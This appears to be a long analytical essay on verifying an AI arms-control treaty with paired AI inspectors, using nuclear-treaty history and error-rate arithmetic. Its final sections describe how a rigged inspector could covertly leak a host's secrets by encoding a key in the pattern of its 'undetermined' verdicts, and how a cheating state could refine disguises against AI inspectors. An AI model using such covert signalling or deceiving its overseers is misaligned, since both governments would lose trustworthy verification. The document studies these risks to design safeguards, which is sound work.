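In 1986 the computer scientist Richard Cleve proved that two parties cannot completely close this kind of gap by exchanging messages. In his proof, the parties want to flip a fair coin but don't trust each other. If one quits partway, the other still has to name a result, so each always has a fallback ready. Before any messages, the two fallbacks are unrelated and match half the time. By the end they must always match. If the protocol takes 20 messages, the chance of a match has to rise by 50 percentage points over 20 steps, so at least one message raises it by 2.5 points or more. Around that message, one party knows a little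 more than the other about the likely result, and it can bias the coin by quitting when it dislikes that result. Adding messages shrinks the possible bias, roughly in proportion to their number, but never to zero.

Revealing the two inspectors' verdicts a little at a time would therefore narrow the gap but not remove it. A treaty can still ensure that neither state gains by quitting. Cleve's coin toss has to stay fair whichever result the quitter wants. In an inspection, everyone knows that State A wants its own workload to pass, so the treaty can count a verdict that State A refuses to reveal as "violation", and one that State B refuses to reveal as "compliant". In 2008 Gordon, Hazay, Katz and Lindell proved that two parties can compute some functions with complete fairness, including whether two statements are both true, which is the form of both agreement rules.

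Cleve's proof also covers only two parties and their messages. Treaty partners can see who stopped, and they have to deal with each other again over workload 138. They could also load both verdicts onto hardware in the shared data centre and have it release them at the same moment. That hardware would be a third party, which the proof does not cover.

Even with the right defaults, State A learns something by stopping last. If it has tried a new disguise on workload 137, it finds out whether State B's inspector detected the disguise. Defaults also can't keep a government in the treaty if it decides to leave.

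### Two measurements of one explosion

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured the same nuclear explosions in parallel. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither had ratified it, but both said they were keeping to it. From 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, based on seismic readings taken outside Soviet territory.

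*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that US seismic estimates of Soviet nuclear tests were badly calibrated. The American formulas came mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep under the site weakens seismic waves. Waves from the Soviet site in Kazakhstan arrived stronger, so the formulas made Soviet tests look bigger than they were. The same formulas gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska. In 1977 a US Air Force review panel accepted that the estimates needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to avoid underestimating any Soviet test. With the full correction, the Soviet readings were consistent with tests at or below the treaty limit. An AI inspector trained mostly on its own country's workloads could misjudge a rival's in the same way.

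The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, the shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens gives the yield. Paine was not a neutral critic, because he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favoured a test ban. But the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic measurement.

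To settle the matter, the two governments agreed that both would measure two explosions, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes this as the first chance for scientists from the rival weapons laboratories to work together. At the Nevada test on 17 August, the American method, CORRTEX, gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, which indicated that the United States had exceeded the limit. Soviet seismic instruments gave 140 kilotons, which was within it.

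Neither government objected. The US ambassador to the talks said the yield was clearly below the limit, and van der Vink and Paine note that the CORRTEX reading was within the method's claimed uncertainty of 30%. The mismatch caused no deadlock because neither side wanted one. If a treaty had required both instruments to read below 150 kilotons, with no margin for error, the test would not have been cleared. The result also shows that a national inspector does not always err in its own side's favour.

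Both sides could still use the experiment for their own purposes. On 14 September 1988, the day of the second explosion, the White House said that the two tests had demonstrated the effectiveness of CORRTEX and should allow Moscow to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). There had been little time by then to analyse the data.

The two countries ratified the treaty in 1990. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies credits the trust the scientists built, while van der Vink and Paine regard the technical dispute as largely spurious, a way for opponents of a full test ban to gain time. These accounts are compatible, because the experiment gave both governments a respectable way to settle once they wanted to.

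### Inspecting each other's missiles

The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and each country sent its own inspectors to check the other's compliance. For thirteen years, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked what left the gate, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. START I and New START, which limited long-range weapons, also relied on mutual inspections. Baker reports that the three treaties set annual quotas of 10 to 28 inspections, that inspectors could visit only declared sites, and that they mostly did simple tasks such as counting and measuring lengths.

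Under the INF Treaty, inspectors wrote a factual report before leaving a site, and an escort from the host state signed it. The inspectors and their hosts didn't have to agree on whether the treaty was being kept, and each government later drew its own conclusions. Two AI inspectors could likewise report that a job ran a certain routine 4,000 times and leave their governments to decide whether that was a violation. This would remove some disputes, but fewer than with missiles, because saying what a piece of code is for takes more interpretation than saying how long a missile is.

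Simpler rules also helped. START I had complicated rules on how many warheads to count for each type of missile. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads actually on the missile they were inspecting.

Inspectors saw only what the host declared, so satellites and spies had to find anything at undeclared sites. In the database that Andersson Sundén and colleagues used, all ten clauses that forbid interference with such national monitoring come from bilateral treaties. Paired AI inspectors would also see only what the host declares, so intelligence gathering would need similar protection under an AI agreement.

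Baker found no widely accepted case of either side trying to keep far more long-range weapons than these treaties allowed. This could mean that the inspections deterred cheating or that neither side wanted to cheat, so it is only modest evidence that the inspections worked.

Refusal proved harder to deal with than disagreement. The United States and Russia had carried out more than 300 New START inspections when the pandemic stopped them in 2020. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from returning, and in January 2023 the US State Department declared that this refusal broke the treaty. In effect, the department counted non-cooperation against the state that refused, as a well-designed default would. Russia suspended its participation a month later, and inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which runs the Uppsala database,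 finds that verification is stronger in bilateral treaties than in multilateral ones, even for equally dangerous weapons, but cites New START's failed renewal as a reason not to expect such agreements to last.

### The dispute over the 9M729

Across the INF Treaty, START I and New START, Baker counts only one allegation of a serious, secret violation. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. INF inspections had ended in 2001. Even if they had continued, inspectors would have had no right to visit an undeclared site.

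According to US intelligence, Russia tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, which the treaty permitted for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Each test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a banned weapon. A pair of inspectors that judged workloads one at a time could miss a similar violation, for instance if State A trained a model to find targets in one workload and trained it to fire without waiting in another.

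Russia said the missile's range was only 480 km. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty by deploying missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire banned missiles. In January 2019 Russian officers displayed the missile's launch canister to foreign military attachés near Moscow. The United States and its main allies stayed away, arguing that a stationary exhibit could not show how far the missile flew. The United States left the treaty that August. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had fired 9M729s at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 km, which would make Russia's range figure false.

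Neither agreement rule would have settled the dispute. Under agree-to-accuse, Russia could have blocked any finding against itself. Under agree-to-clear, the missile would have remained uncleared, much as it did in practice, while Russia kept building it. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, since it did find the missile. The United States lacked a way to make Russia give the missile up. A Carnegie Endowment (2010) discussion of nuclear disarmament similarly endorses the view that verification has historically worked much better than enforcement.

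Paired inspectors would have an advantage over the governments in this dispute because both would read the same authenticated files. Washington's case depended on intelligence it would not publish, whereas State B could support its case by pointing to a line of code that State A already had.

### What to do about a mismatch

The agreement could require each inspector to commit to a reason along with its verdict, so that neither side could invent one after seeing the other's answer. For workload 137, State B's inspector would cite the routine in the code, and State A's would cite the logs that suggest the job never ran it. The engineers would then know that they had to find out whether the routine ran. But an AI system can easily produce plausible reasons, so the agreement should count only those that refer to specific evidence in the package. A precise reason also shows State A which trace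 exposed it, and State A may hide that trace better next time.

The shared data centre could settle the factual question by rerunning that part of the job and recording whether the routine ran. A different kind of evidence usually adds more than a repeat of the same kind. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that if one seismic method is accurate to within a factor of 2, combining two independent methods reduces this to 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. Combining methods does not remove a calibration error that they share, so the states need cases with known answers to correct it.

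The 1974 treaty provided for an exchange of data on tests of known size, but only after both sides had ratified it. Ratification stalled partly because some US senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately. The exchange would have made those measurements more accurate, but it did not take place until June 1988. Rivals who plan to use paired inspectors should exchange known workloads before they sign an agreement.

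If the inspectors agree on the facts but disagree about the rule, as they might over the officer who has ten seconds to object, new evidence won't help. The case has to go back to the negotiators, who could apply their answer only to later workloads to make it easier for State A to accept.

Treaties differ on whether a challenge inspection, in which one state demands a visit to a suspicious site, goes ahead by default. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, at least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council would have to approve an on-site inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The second rule makes an inspection much easier to start, but no member had requested one when a review published by NDU Press (2018) examined the issue. The review finds this unsurprising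 because the accused state can still refuse to let the inspectors in.

A treaty between two states has no council to vote on visits, but its drafters could let any mismatch between the two inspectors' findings automatically trigger one, up to an annual quota.

Graded responses would give State B options between ignoring a mismatch and leaving the treaty. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had a mild version, the "whoops" clause, which allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. As stronger steps, Daley suggests closer inspection or suspending access to each other's markets. The United States tried intermediate measures over the 9M729 in December 2017, when it restricted exports to two Russian companies and began research on a similar missile of its own, but Russia kept the 9M729. A state could also keep its violations just small enough to avoid the next step. Small penalties probably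 work best on a government that wants to stay in the agreement and has been careless or tempted.

If all of this failed, the states could let a neutral tie-breaker decide, but they would then have to trust an outsider after all.

### How much proof is enough

All these remedies depend on how much doubt a government will accept. Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argues that judging whether a rival is cooperating is itself a political problem, and that those involved use arguments about verification to get the security policy they already want. She finds that agreements on verification succeed when the most important players at home and abroad want the treaty and think that workable checks will not cost too much.

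The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit fits her argument well. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted seismic estimates with an uncertainty of a factor of 2, which van der Vink and Paine put at about 2.5 by the stricter convention of the 1980s. Both administrations reasoned that they would notice repeated cheating, and that a single large test that escaped notice would give the Soviet Union little military benefit. The Reagan administration called a factor of 2 inadequate, although methods had improved. One of its officials told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But the chance that a 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or less was below 1 in 40.

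In June 1988 the director of the US arms control agency testified that the United States called Soviet violations likely because it could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. He treated a failure to clear the Soviet Union as evidence against it. Requiring both inspectors to agree before clearing a country would invite the same argument, since people could treat every "undetermined" finding as a reason for suspicion.

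The standard can also vary with the treaty. Baker notes that the George W. Bush administration's Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no verification measures of its own. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, pointed out that many Republican senators later held the Obama administration's New START treaty to a markedly different standard.

Governments have tried to define a standard that does not depend on who is in office. Paul Nitze, who negotiated the INF Treaty for the United States, said that verification is effective if it reveals any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side the benefit. Secretary of State James Baker added that it should also reveal patterns of marginal violations, as New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* recounts. The standard helps with some choices. If State A could copy a banned model in an hour, a 60-day dispute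 procedure that let it use the model in the meantime would fail Nitze's test. But people can still disagree about what is militarily significant. Reagan officials claimed that violations of 300 to 450 kilotons mattered more than they had in 1974 because Soviet warheads had become smaller. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*, Krass finds no general answer to the book title's question.

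It is hard to prove that someone's doubts are tactical, because a sincere sceptic and an opponent of the treaty will ask for the same extra evidence. Some technical objections also turn out to be right. Gallagher's argument helps explain why more accurate instruments may not end a dispute, but it is less useful for deciding whose doubts to dismiss.

Her argument still counts against paired inspectors. She thinks adversarial verification, in which each side checks the other for itself, adds to the temptation to cheat or spy and is very hard to keep stable. She recommends that rivals make more verification decisions together and try to reassure each other as well as catch violations. State A and State B could do some of this by agreeing on tolerances before either knows whose workloads the tolerances will excuse. If honest inspectors disagreed on 1% of cases, checking 400 workloads a year would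 produce about four disputes. A treaty that described up to ten a year as normal would make it harder for the treaty's opponents in either capital to present the fourth as proof of cheating, though a government that already wanted to leave could still do so.

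## Whether two inspectors make fewer mistakes than one

A second inspector catches some of the first one's mistakes but also makes its own. The agreement rule determines which kind of mistake becomes rarer, and the size of the reduction depends on how often both inspectors err on the same workloads.

### Error rates when mistakes are independent

Let p be the chance that an inspector misses a violation, and q the chance that it wrongly flags a compliant workload. Suppose at first that both inspectors are honest and equally accurate, and never answer "undetermined". Suppose too that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

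Under the agree-to-accuse rule, a violation escapes if either inspector misses it (probability 2p − p²), and a false alarm occurs only if both wrongly flag the same compliant workload (q²). Under agree-to-clear, a violation escapes only if both inspectors miss it (p²), and a compliant workload fails to get clearance if either inspector flags it (2q − q²). A false alarm under agree-to-clear is milder, since the host goes without clearance but does not face a declared violation.

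Suppose two of State A's 200 workloads in one year are violations, and each inspector misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant workloads. A single inspector raises 198 × 0.05 = 9.9 false alarms a year. Under agree-to-accuse, where both inspectors must flag a workload, the pair raises about 0.5 false alarms but misses 19% of violations. Under agree-to-clear, where both must clear it, the pair misses 1% of violations but raises about 19.3 false alarms.

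Agree-to-accuse makes each accusation much more believable. A single inspector makes about 11.7 accusations a year, of which 1.8, or 15%, are right. When two inspectors must agree before accusing, they make about 2.1 a year, and 77% are right.

All these rates are assumptions. To measure the real rates, the states need workloads whose true status both sides accept, and records of past inspections cannot provide them. A workload that passed may be a violation that the inspector missed, and a state that denies an accusation will not accept that the workload in question was a violation. The states would therefore have to test with artificial violations, which raise the same doubts about realism as they do for a jointly built inspector.

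### What correlation changes

The correlation r measures how much two inspectors' errors overlap. At r = 0 the errors are independent, and at r = 1 the inspectors err on exactly the same workloads. If each inspector misses violations at rate p, the chance that both miss a given violation is p² + r·p(1−p). This formula rearranges the definition of correlation in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a paper on combining AI agents. If each inspector wrongly flags compliant workloads at rate q, replacing p with q gives the chance that both wrongly flag a given compliant workload.

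The error rates under each rule are then:

- Agree-to-accuse: misses 2p − [p² + r·p(1−p)], false alarms q² + r·q(1−q)
- Agree-to-clear: misses p² + r·p(1−p), false alarms 2q − [q² + r·q(1−q)]

| Arrangement | Violations missed | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 10% | 9.9 |
| Agree-to-accuse, r = 0 | 19% | 0.5 |
| Agree-to-accuse, r = 0.5 | 14.5% | 5.2 |
| Agree-to-clear, r = 0 | 1% | 19.3 |
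| Agree-to-clear, r = 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.6 |

The more correlated the two inspectors' errors are, the closer every figure gets to that of a single inspector. At r = 0.5, only about 25% of accusations under agree-to-accuse are right, compared with 77% when the inspectors are independent. The miss rates under the two rules add up to 2p for any r, so a change in r that lowers the miss rate under one rule raises it by the same amount under the other.

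Inspectors whose errors are correlated also disagree less. If the states treat every mismatch as an open dispute, independent inspectors produce about 19 disputes a year over State A's workloads, and inspectors with r = 0.5 produce about 10. Governments might welcome the drop as a sign that the system is working, when it happens because the inspectors make more of the same mistakes.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

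Two inspectors can make the same errors even if their builders never meet, because some cases are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee worked out this idea for ordinary software, and Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies it to AI systems that check each other. Suppose 80% of violations are easy and each inspector misses 2.5% of them, while the other 20% are well hidden and each misses 40%. Suppose also that the inspectors' errors are independent within each group. Each inspector then misses 10% of violations overall, but both miss the same violation 3.25% of the time, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent overall. Their errors have a correlation of r = 0.25, even though the inspectors share no code, data or staff.

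In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

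Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. Many of these shared failures involved programs from both universities. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times (r = 0.22), when about two would be expected by chance.

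About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds numbers. More than one student overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several mistakes that others also made.

Some supporters of using several program versions criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of describing it inaccurately. The researchers had tested one small program, and concluded that a system with multiple versions may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently. They did not claim that multiple versions were useless.

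*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. It had 23 models write the launch program in three programming languages. Several of the models were from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family, and many were American. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed the same test 429 times, compared with an expected 115. There were 158 pairs of programs from different coding agents in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs failed exactly the same tests.

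The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them. Others went wrong because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle. Two AI inspectors could misread a vague treaty clause in the same way, even if different countries built them.

Redundancy still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three programs vote, average failures per million tests fell from 387 to 131. Much of the gain came from outvoting a few bad programs, including one that failed more than 10,000 times on its own. None of the OpenAI Codex programs that passed the first tests ever failed, so a buyer who knew that in advance would have done better with one of them than with an average group of three. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure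 Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, covering 224 problems and twelve models. It also found that mixing models helps, although their programs still fail on the same tests far more often than independent programs would.

### How often language models err together

An inspector judges evidence, which is a different task from writing a program. Several studies have measured the errors that language models share when they answer questions or act as judges.

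*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of multiple-choice results, one with 71 models and the other with 349. In the smaller collection, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong answers. In the larger collection, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points in the smaller collection and 7 in the larger. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

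These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both err. They are not values of r, which depends on how often both err. If the only possible verdicts are "compliant" and "violation", two inspectors that are both wrong always give the same answer.

Simple agreement is also a poor measure, because accurate inspectors often agree even if their errors are independent. Two inspectors who are each right in 90% of cases will give the same verdict in 82% of them by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues correct for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their measure divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with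 others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

The closest measurement of r for AI judges comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). The judges chose the better of two answers to a question, and the paper compared their choices with trusted labels. Ten judges based on five small open-weight models had an average r of 0.21. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three rival American companies, the average was 0.56 on 400 pairs of answers, with a plausible range of 0.42 to 0.68. Each of the three was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The r of 0.5 in the example is therefore close to the value for the leading American models on this task.

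The correlation between leading models and the small ones was only 0.07. A state could make a pair more independent by combining a leading model with a small one, but the pair would be less accurate. If one inspector misses 10% of violations and a weaker one misses 34%, with a correlation of 0.07 between them, agree-to-accuse misses about 40%. A state whose AI industry is well behind its rival's might provide the weaker inspector in such a pair.

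Adding more inspectors doesn't necessarily reduce mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but it was sometimes outvoted. Even a different type of AI may make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one of the decision models, which are another kind of AI judge.

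### Whether American and Chinese models differ enough

Nobody seems to have published r for a leading American and a leading Chinese model on anything like compliance verdicts. Hossain and colleagues included a small Qwen model but no leading Chinese one, and Ron and colleagues did not separate their results by country. The evidence on companies is discouraging, because leading models from different American companies had an average r of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

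Ghanem points out that different vendors may still train on much of the same public text and code. Building the models in different countries does little to change that, and if one country trained its model on the outputs of the other's, the two would be even more alike. Secret training data could make them less alike. Each state knows its own military workloads and methods of concealment, so its inspector may recognise things that the other's does not. It is an open question whether this would outweigh the effect of the shared public data.

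Cautious states would assume a high r until they had measured it. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for AI systems that check computing infrastructure, similarly treats checkers from one model family as highly correlated, up to r = 1, unless there is better evidence. Two rivals could begin with r = 0.5 for inspectors from different countries and lower it if tests justified that.

Such tests would be manageable at the error rates in the example. Out of 300 agreed violations, two independent inspectors would both miss about three, and two with r = 0.5 would both miss about 16. Testing gets much harder as the inspectors improve. If each missed one violation in 1,000, both would miss about one in a million if their errors were independent, and one in 2,000 at r = 0.5. The states would need millions of agreed violations to confirm the lower figure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental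 Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli make the same objection about aircraft software and other life-critical programs. They argue that no experiment can establish independence at very high levels of reliability.

A test on ordinary cases could also be falsely reassuring, because a cheating host chooses which violations the inspectors see. State A can privately try disguises on its own inspector until one works. That disguise has a 10% chance of fooling State B's inspector if the two inspectors' errors are independent, but a 55% chance if the correlation between their errors is r = 0.5.

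### If an inspector favours its own state

If State A goes further and builds an inspector that always passes its own workloads, agree-to-accuse catches none of State A's violations. Under agree-to-clear, the result depends only on State B's inspector, so it is the same as with one inspector, with 10% of violations missed and 9.9 false alarms a year.

State A's inspector would have a high overall accuracy. If 2 of 200 workloads are violations, an inspector that always answers "compliant" is right 99% of the time, while an honest inspector with the assumed error rates is right about 95% of the time. The states would need to compare performance on known violations separately, using tests the inspector could not distinguish from real inspections.

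If State B's inspector is just as biased and flags everything from State A, each rule gives the same answer every time, and neither state learns anything from the inspection.

A neutral third inspector would break the tie in a majority vote, because one partisan inspector always votes "compliant" and the other always votes "violation". The table gives the results when the neutral inspector is honest, all honest inspectors have the assumed error rates, and their errors are independent.

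| State A's inspector | State B's inspector | Agree-to-accuse | Agree-to-clear | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 19% missed, 0.5 false alarms | 1% missed, 19.3 false alarms | 2.8% missed, 1.4 false alarms |
| Always clears | Honest | 100% missed, none | 10% missed, 9.9 false alarms | 19% missed, 0.5 false alarms |
| Always clears | Always accuses | 100% missed, none | 0% missed, 198 false alarms | 10% missed, 9.9 false alarms |

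Three honest inspectors deciding by majority make fewer errors of both kinds than a single inspector, which no pair can do. If two of the three are partisan, the group performs only as well as the neutral inspector, and whoever captures that inspector controls every contested verdict. State A, for example, would then have two of the three votes and could pass anything.

Correlation makes the majority's performance hard to predict. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) notes that the correlation between pairs does not determine how often a whole group fails together. Among three honest inspectors with r = 0.5, both inspectors in any pair miss 5.5% of violations. If every pair misses the same violations, the majority also misses 5.5%. But if the pairs miss mostly different violations and all three inspectors miss only 1% together, the majority misses 14.5%, more than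 a single inspector would. The states would have to measure how often all three fail together, as well as how often each pair does.

### National slant

An AI inspector may favour its own country even if nobody rigged it. *Echoes of Power* (2025) put 50 geopolitical questions to the American ChatGPT and the Chinese DeepSeek, and found that each reflected its home country's interests. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave models competing American, British, Soviet and Chinese accounts of historical events. The models favoured particular national accounts, and simply telling them to be unbiased had little effect.

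In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five Chinese models, five American and one European on seven disputes between the United States and China. To separate real leanings from a habit of agreeing, they asked about each statement and its reverse, so that a model that agreed with both would score zero. On a scale from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-American), the Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the American ones +0.12. The gap between the two groups ranged from 0.14 on the role of the dollar to 1.50 on Taiwan.

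Language mattered about as much as nationality. All 11 models gave more pro-Chinese answers in Mandarin than in English, by an average of 0.84 points. Portuguese, which the team added as a comparison, shifted their answers about a seventh as much. An inspector might therefore judge the same workload differently depending on whether the engineers wrote their notes in English or Mandarin.

These studies measured opinions on political questions, most of which have no agreed answer. Slant probably matters less when an inspector checks a log to see whether a routine ran, because that question does have an agreed answer. It could matter more when an inspector has to interpret a vague rule, for example to judge whether an officer with ten seconds to object really makes the decision.

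An experiment by Goel and colleagues suggests another way for an honest inspector to favour its own side. They had nine models judge whether other models' answers to difficult questions were correct. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and an American Llama model as 67% correct, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test. Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own company. If State A's military models and its inspector came from the same developer, the inspector might overlook a flaw because it would have made the same mistake.

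A mildly biased inspector does much less damage than a rigged one. Suppose State A's inspector misses 15% of State A's violations and wrongly flags 3% of its compliant workloads, while State B's inspector misses 7% of the same violations and wrongly flags 8% of the same compliant workloads. If their errors are otherwise independent, the agree-to-accuse rule misses about 21% of violations and raises 0.5 false alarms a year, while the agree-to-clear rule misses 1% and raises about 21 false alarms. These figures are close to those for two unbiased inspectors because the two biases partly offset each other.

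The states could test each inspector for bias by giving it the same workload several times, with different country names and in both languages. They would not need to agree on the correct verdict, because any change in the inspector's verdict would reveal bias.

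## What each design reveals, and to whom

A host may refuse even an accurate inspector, because access that proves compliance can also expose military weakness. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this conflict between transparency and security to explain why arms control is so rare. In Daley's summary of their argument, what a state sees while checking a rival's compliance may reveal weaknesses the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The conflict is worst when satellites and spies are not enough and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and banned work go on side by side.

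Its severity depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, compare missiles in silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognise. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are big industrial sites, but one cluster of chips may serve companies, intelligence agencies and the military. A state checking only the size of a training run could also learn how quickly its rival can bring chips into use and which buildings are used for national-security work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that inspectors who came to count chips might notice the site's security systems.

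### Where the host's secrets go

In all three designs, the inspector reads the same files from State A, but State B may learn a good deal from State A's declarations before the inspector opens any files. Information is measured in bits, and n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. Suppose each declaration gives the day a job started and the chip-hours it used, up to 10 million and rounded to the nearest thousand. The day has 365 possible values, or 8.5 bits, and the chip-hours have about 10,000, or 13.3 bits. State A's 200 declarations can therefore hold up to about 4,360 bits a year. Daley warns that even summary reports may reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that a host has to consider what a rival could infer years later by running better AI on stored data.

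A joint inspector reads the files on machines that both states have checked. Its working memory can be erased after each case, but its weights must also stay frozen. If it kept learning from the files, its weights would carry traces of State A's secrets, and State B's engineers might find them when they next updated the model.

A neutral body means more people may see the files, the declarations or the inspector's notes. It may also see more of the site. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* finds that treaties give institutional inspectors access to broader areas. A draft treaty, If Anyone Builds It's *Article X*, would have both the inspected state and its accuser approve the inspectors, who could pass on only information pertinent to the treaty. That limit depends on the inspectors' discretion, and UNSCOM's experience suggests that rivals will also worry about the technicians. The body would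 also hold both sides' secrets, so a single break-in could expose both.

With paired inspectors, the main risk to State A's secrets comes from the machine that State B built alone. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement in which each side supplies computers that it trusts, both sides' computers rerun the declared work, and a cross-check compares the results before anyone shares them. If both machines must produce exactly the same result, State B's machine cannot add a hidden message without causing a mismatch. A cross-check protects reruns better than judgements, however, because two honest inspectors can reach different verdicts.

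| | Joint inspector | Neutral body | Paired inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reads State A's files | A machine that both states built | The body's machine, and perhaps its staff | One machine from each state |
| What may remain afterwards | Logs, or traces in the weights | The same, plus what staff remember | Anything that State B's machine stored |
| Who sees the output | Both governments | The body, then both governments | Both governments |
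| Who could recover more later | Either state, if it gets the machine or logs | The body, a former employee or an intruder | State B, if its machine leaves the building |

The states may want to keep a record in case of a dispute. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an AI auditor that works in a sealed area of a chip and keeps no memory between sessions. It writes a full log of what it read and how it reasoned, then encrypts the log so that only the host can open it, and both sides get a copy. The host can open the log to defend itself, but the other side can keep its copy for decades and wait for a way to break the encryption.

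### How much a verdict can carry

Each verdict has three possible values, so it holds at most log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits. State A's 200 verdicts a year can hold up to about 317 bits, more than a 256-bit encryption key. In principle, someone who had rigged the inspector could read a whole key from a year of verdicts without anything else leaving the building.

An honest inspector would convey much less. If 2 of the 200 workloads were violations and the inspector judged every case correctly, the verdicts would hold about 16 bits. A rigged inspector that used the full capacity would have to return "violation" about a third of the time, and State A would notice. It could more safely slip in ten "undetermined" verdicts a year and encode its message in which ten workloads got them. There are about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten workloads out of 200, so this would carry 54 bits a year, enough for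 a 256-bit key in five years. State A could defeat this method by changing its keys every year.

Capping the number of bits released limits how much information leaks, but not how much harm the leak does, so small secrets are harder to protect this way. Ten bits are enough to identify one radar in a list of 1,000, and one bit can reveal whether a missile defence works against a particular decoy.

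If paired inspectors reveal both verdicts, each workload has nine possible results instead of three, and the limit doubles to about 634 bits a year. That figure overstates the danger to State A, because half of the capacity is in the inspector that State A built. The states could bring the limit back to 317 bits by publishing only the combined result (violation, compliant or disputed), but they would lose some evidence about whether either inspector is biased.

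| What State B learns about State A's 200 workloads | Limit per year |
|---|---|
| Both inspectors' verdicts on each workload | 634 bits |
| One verdict on each workload | 317 bits |
| The number of violations each quarter | 23 bits |
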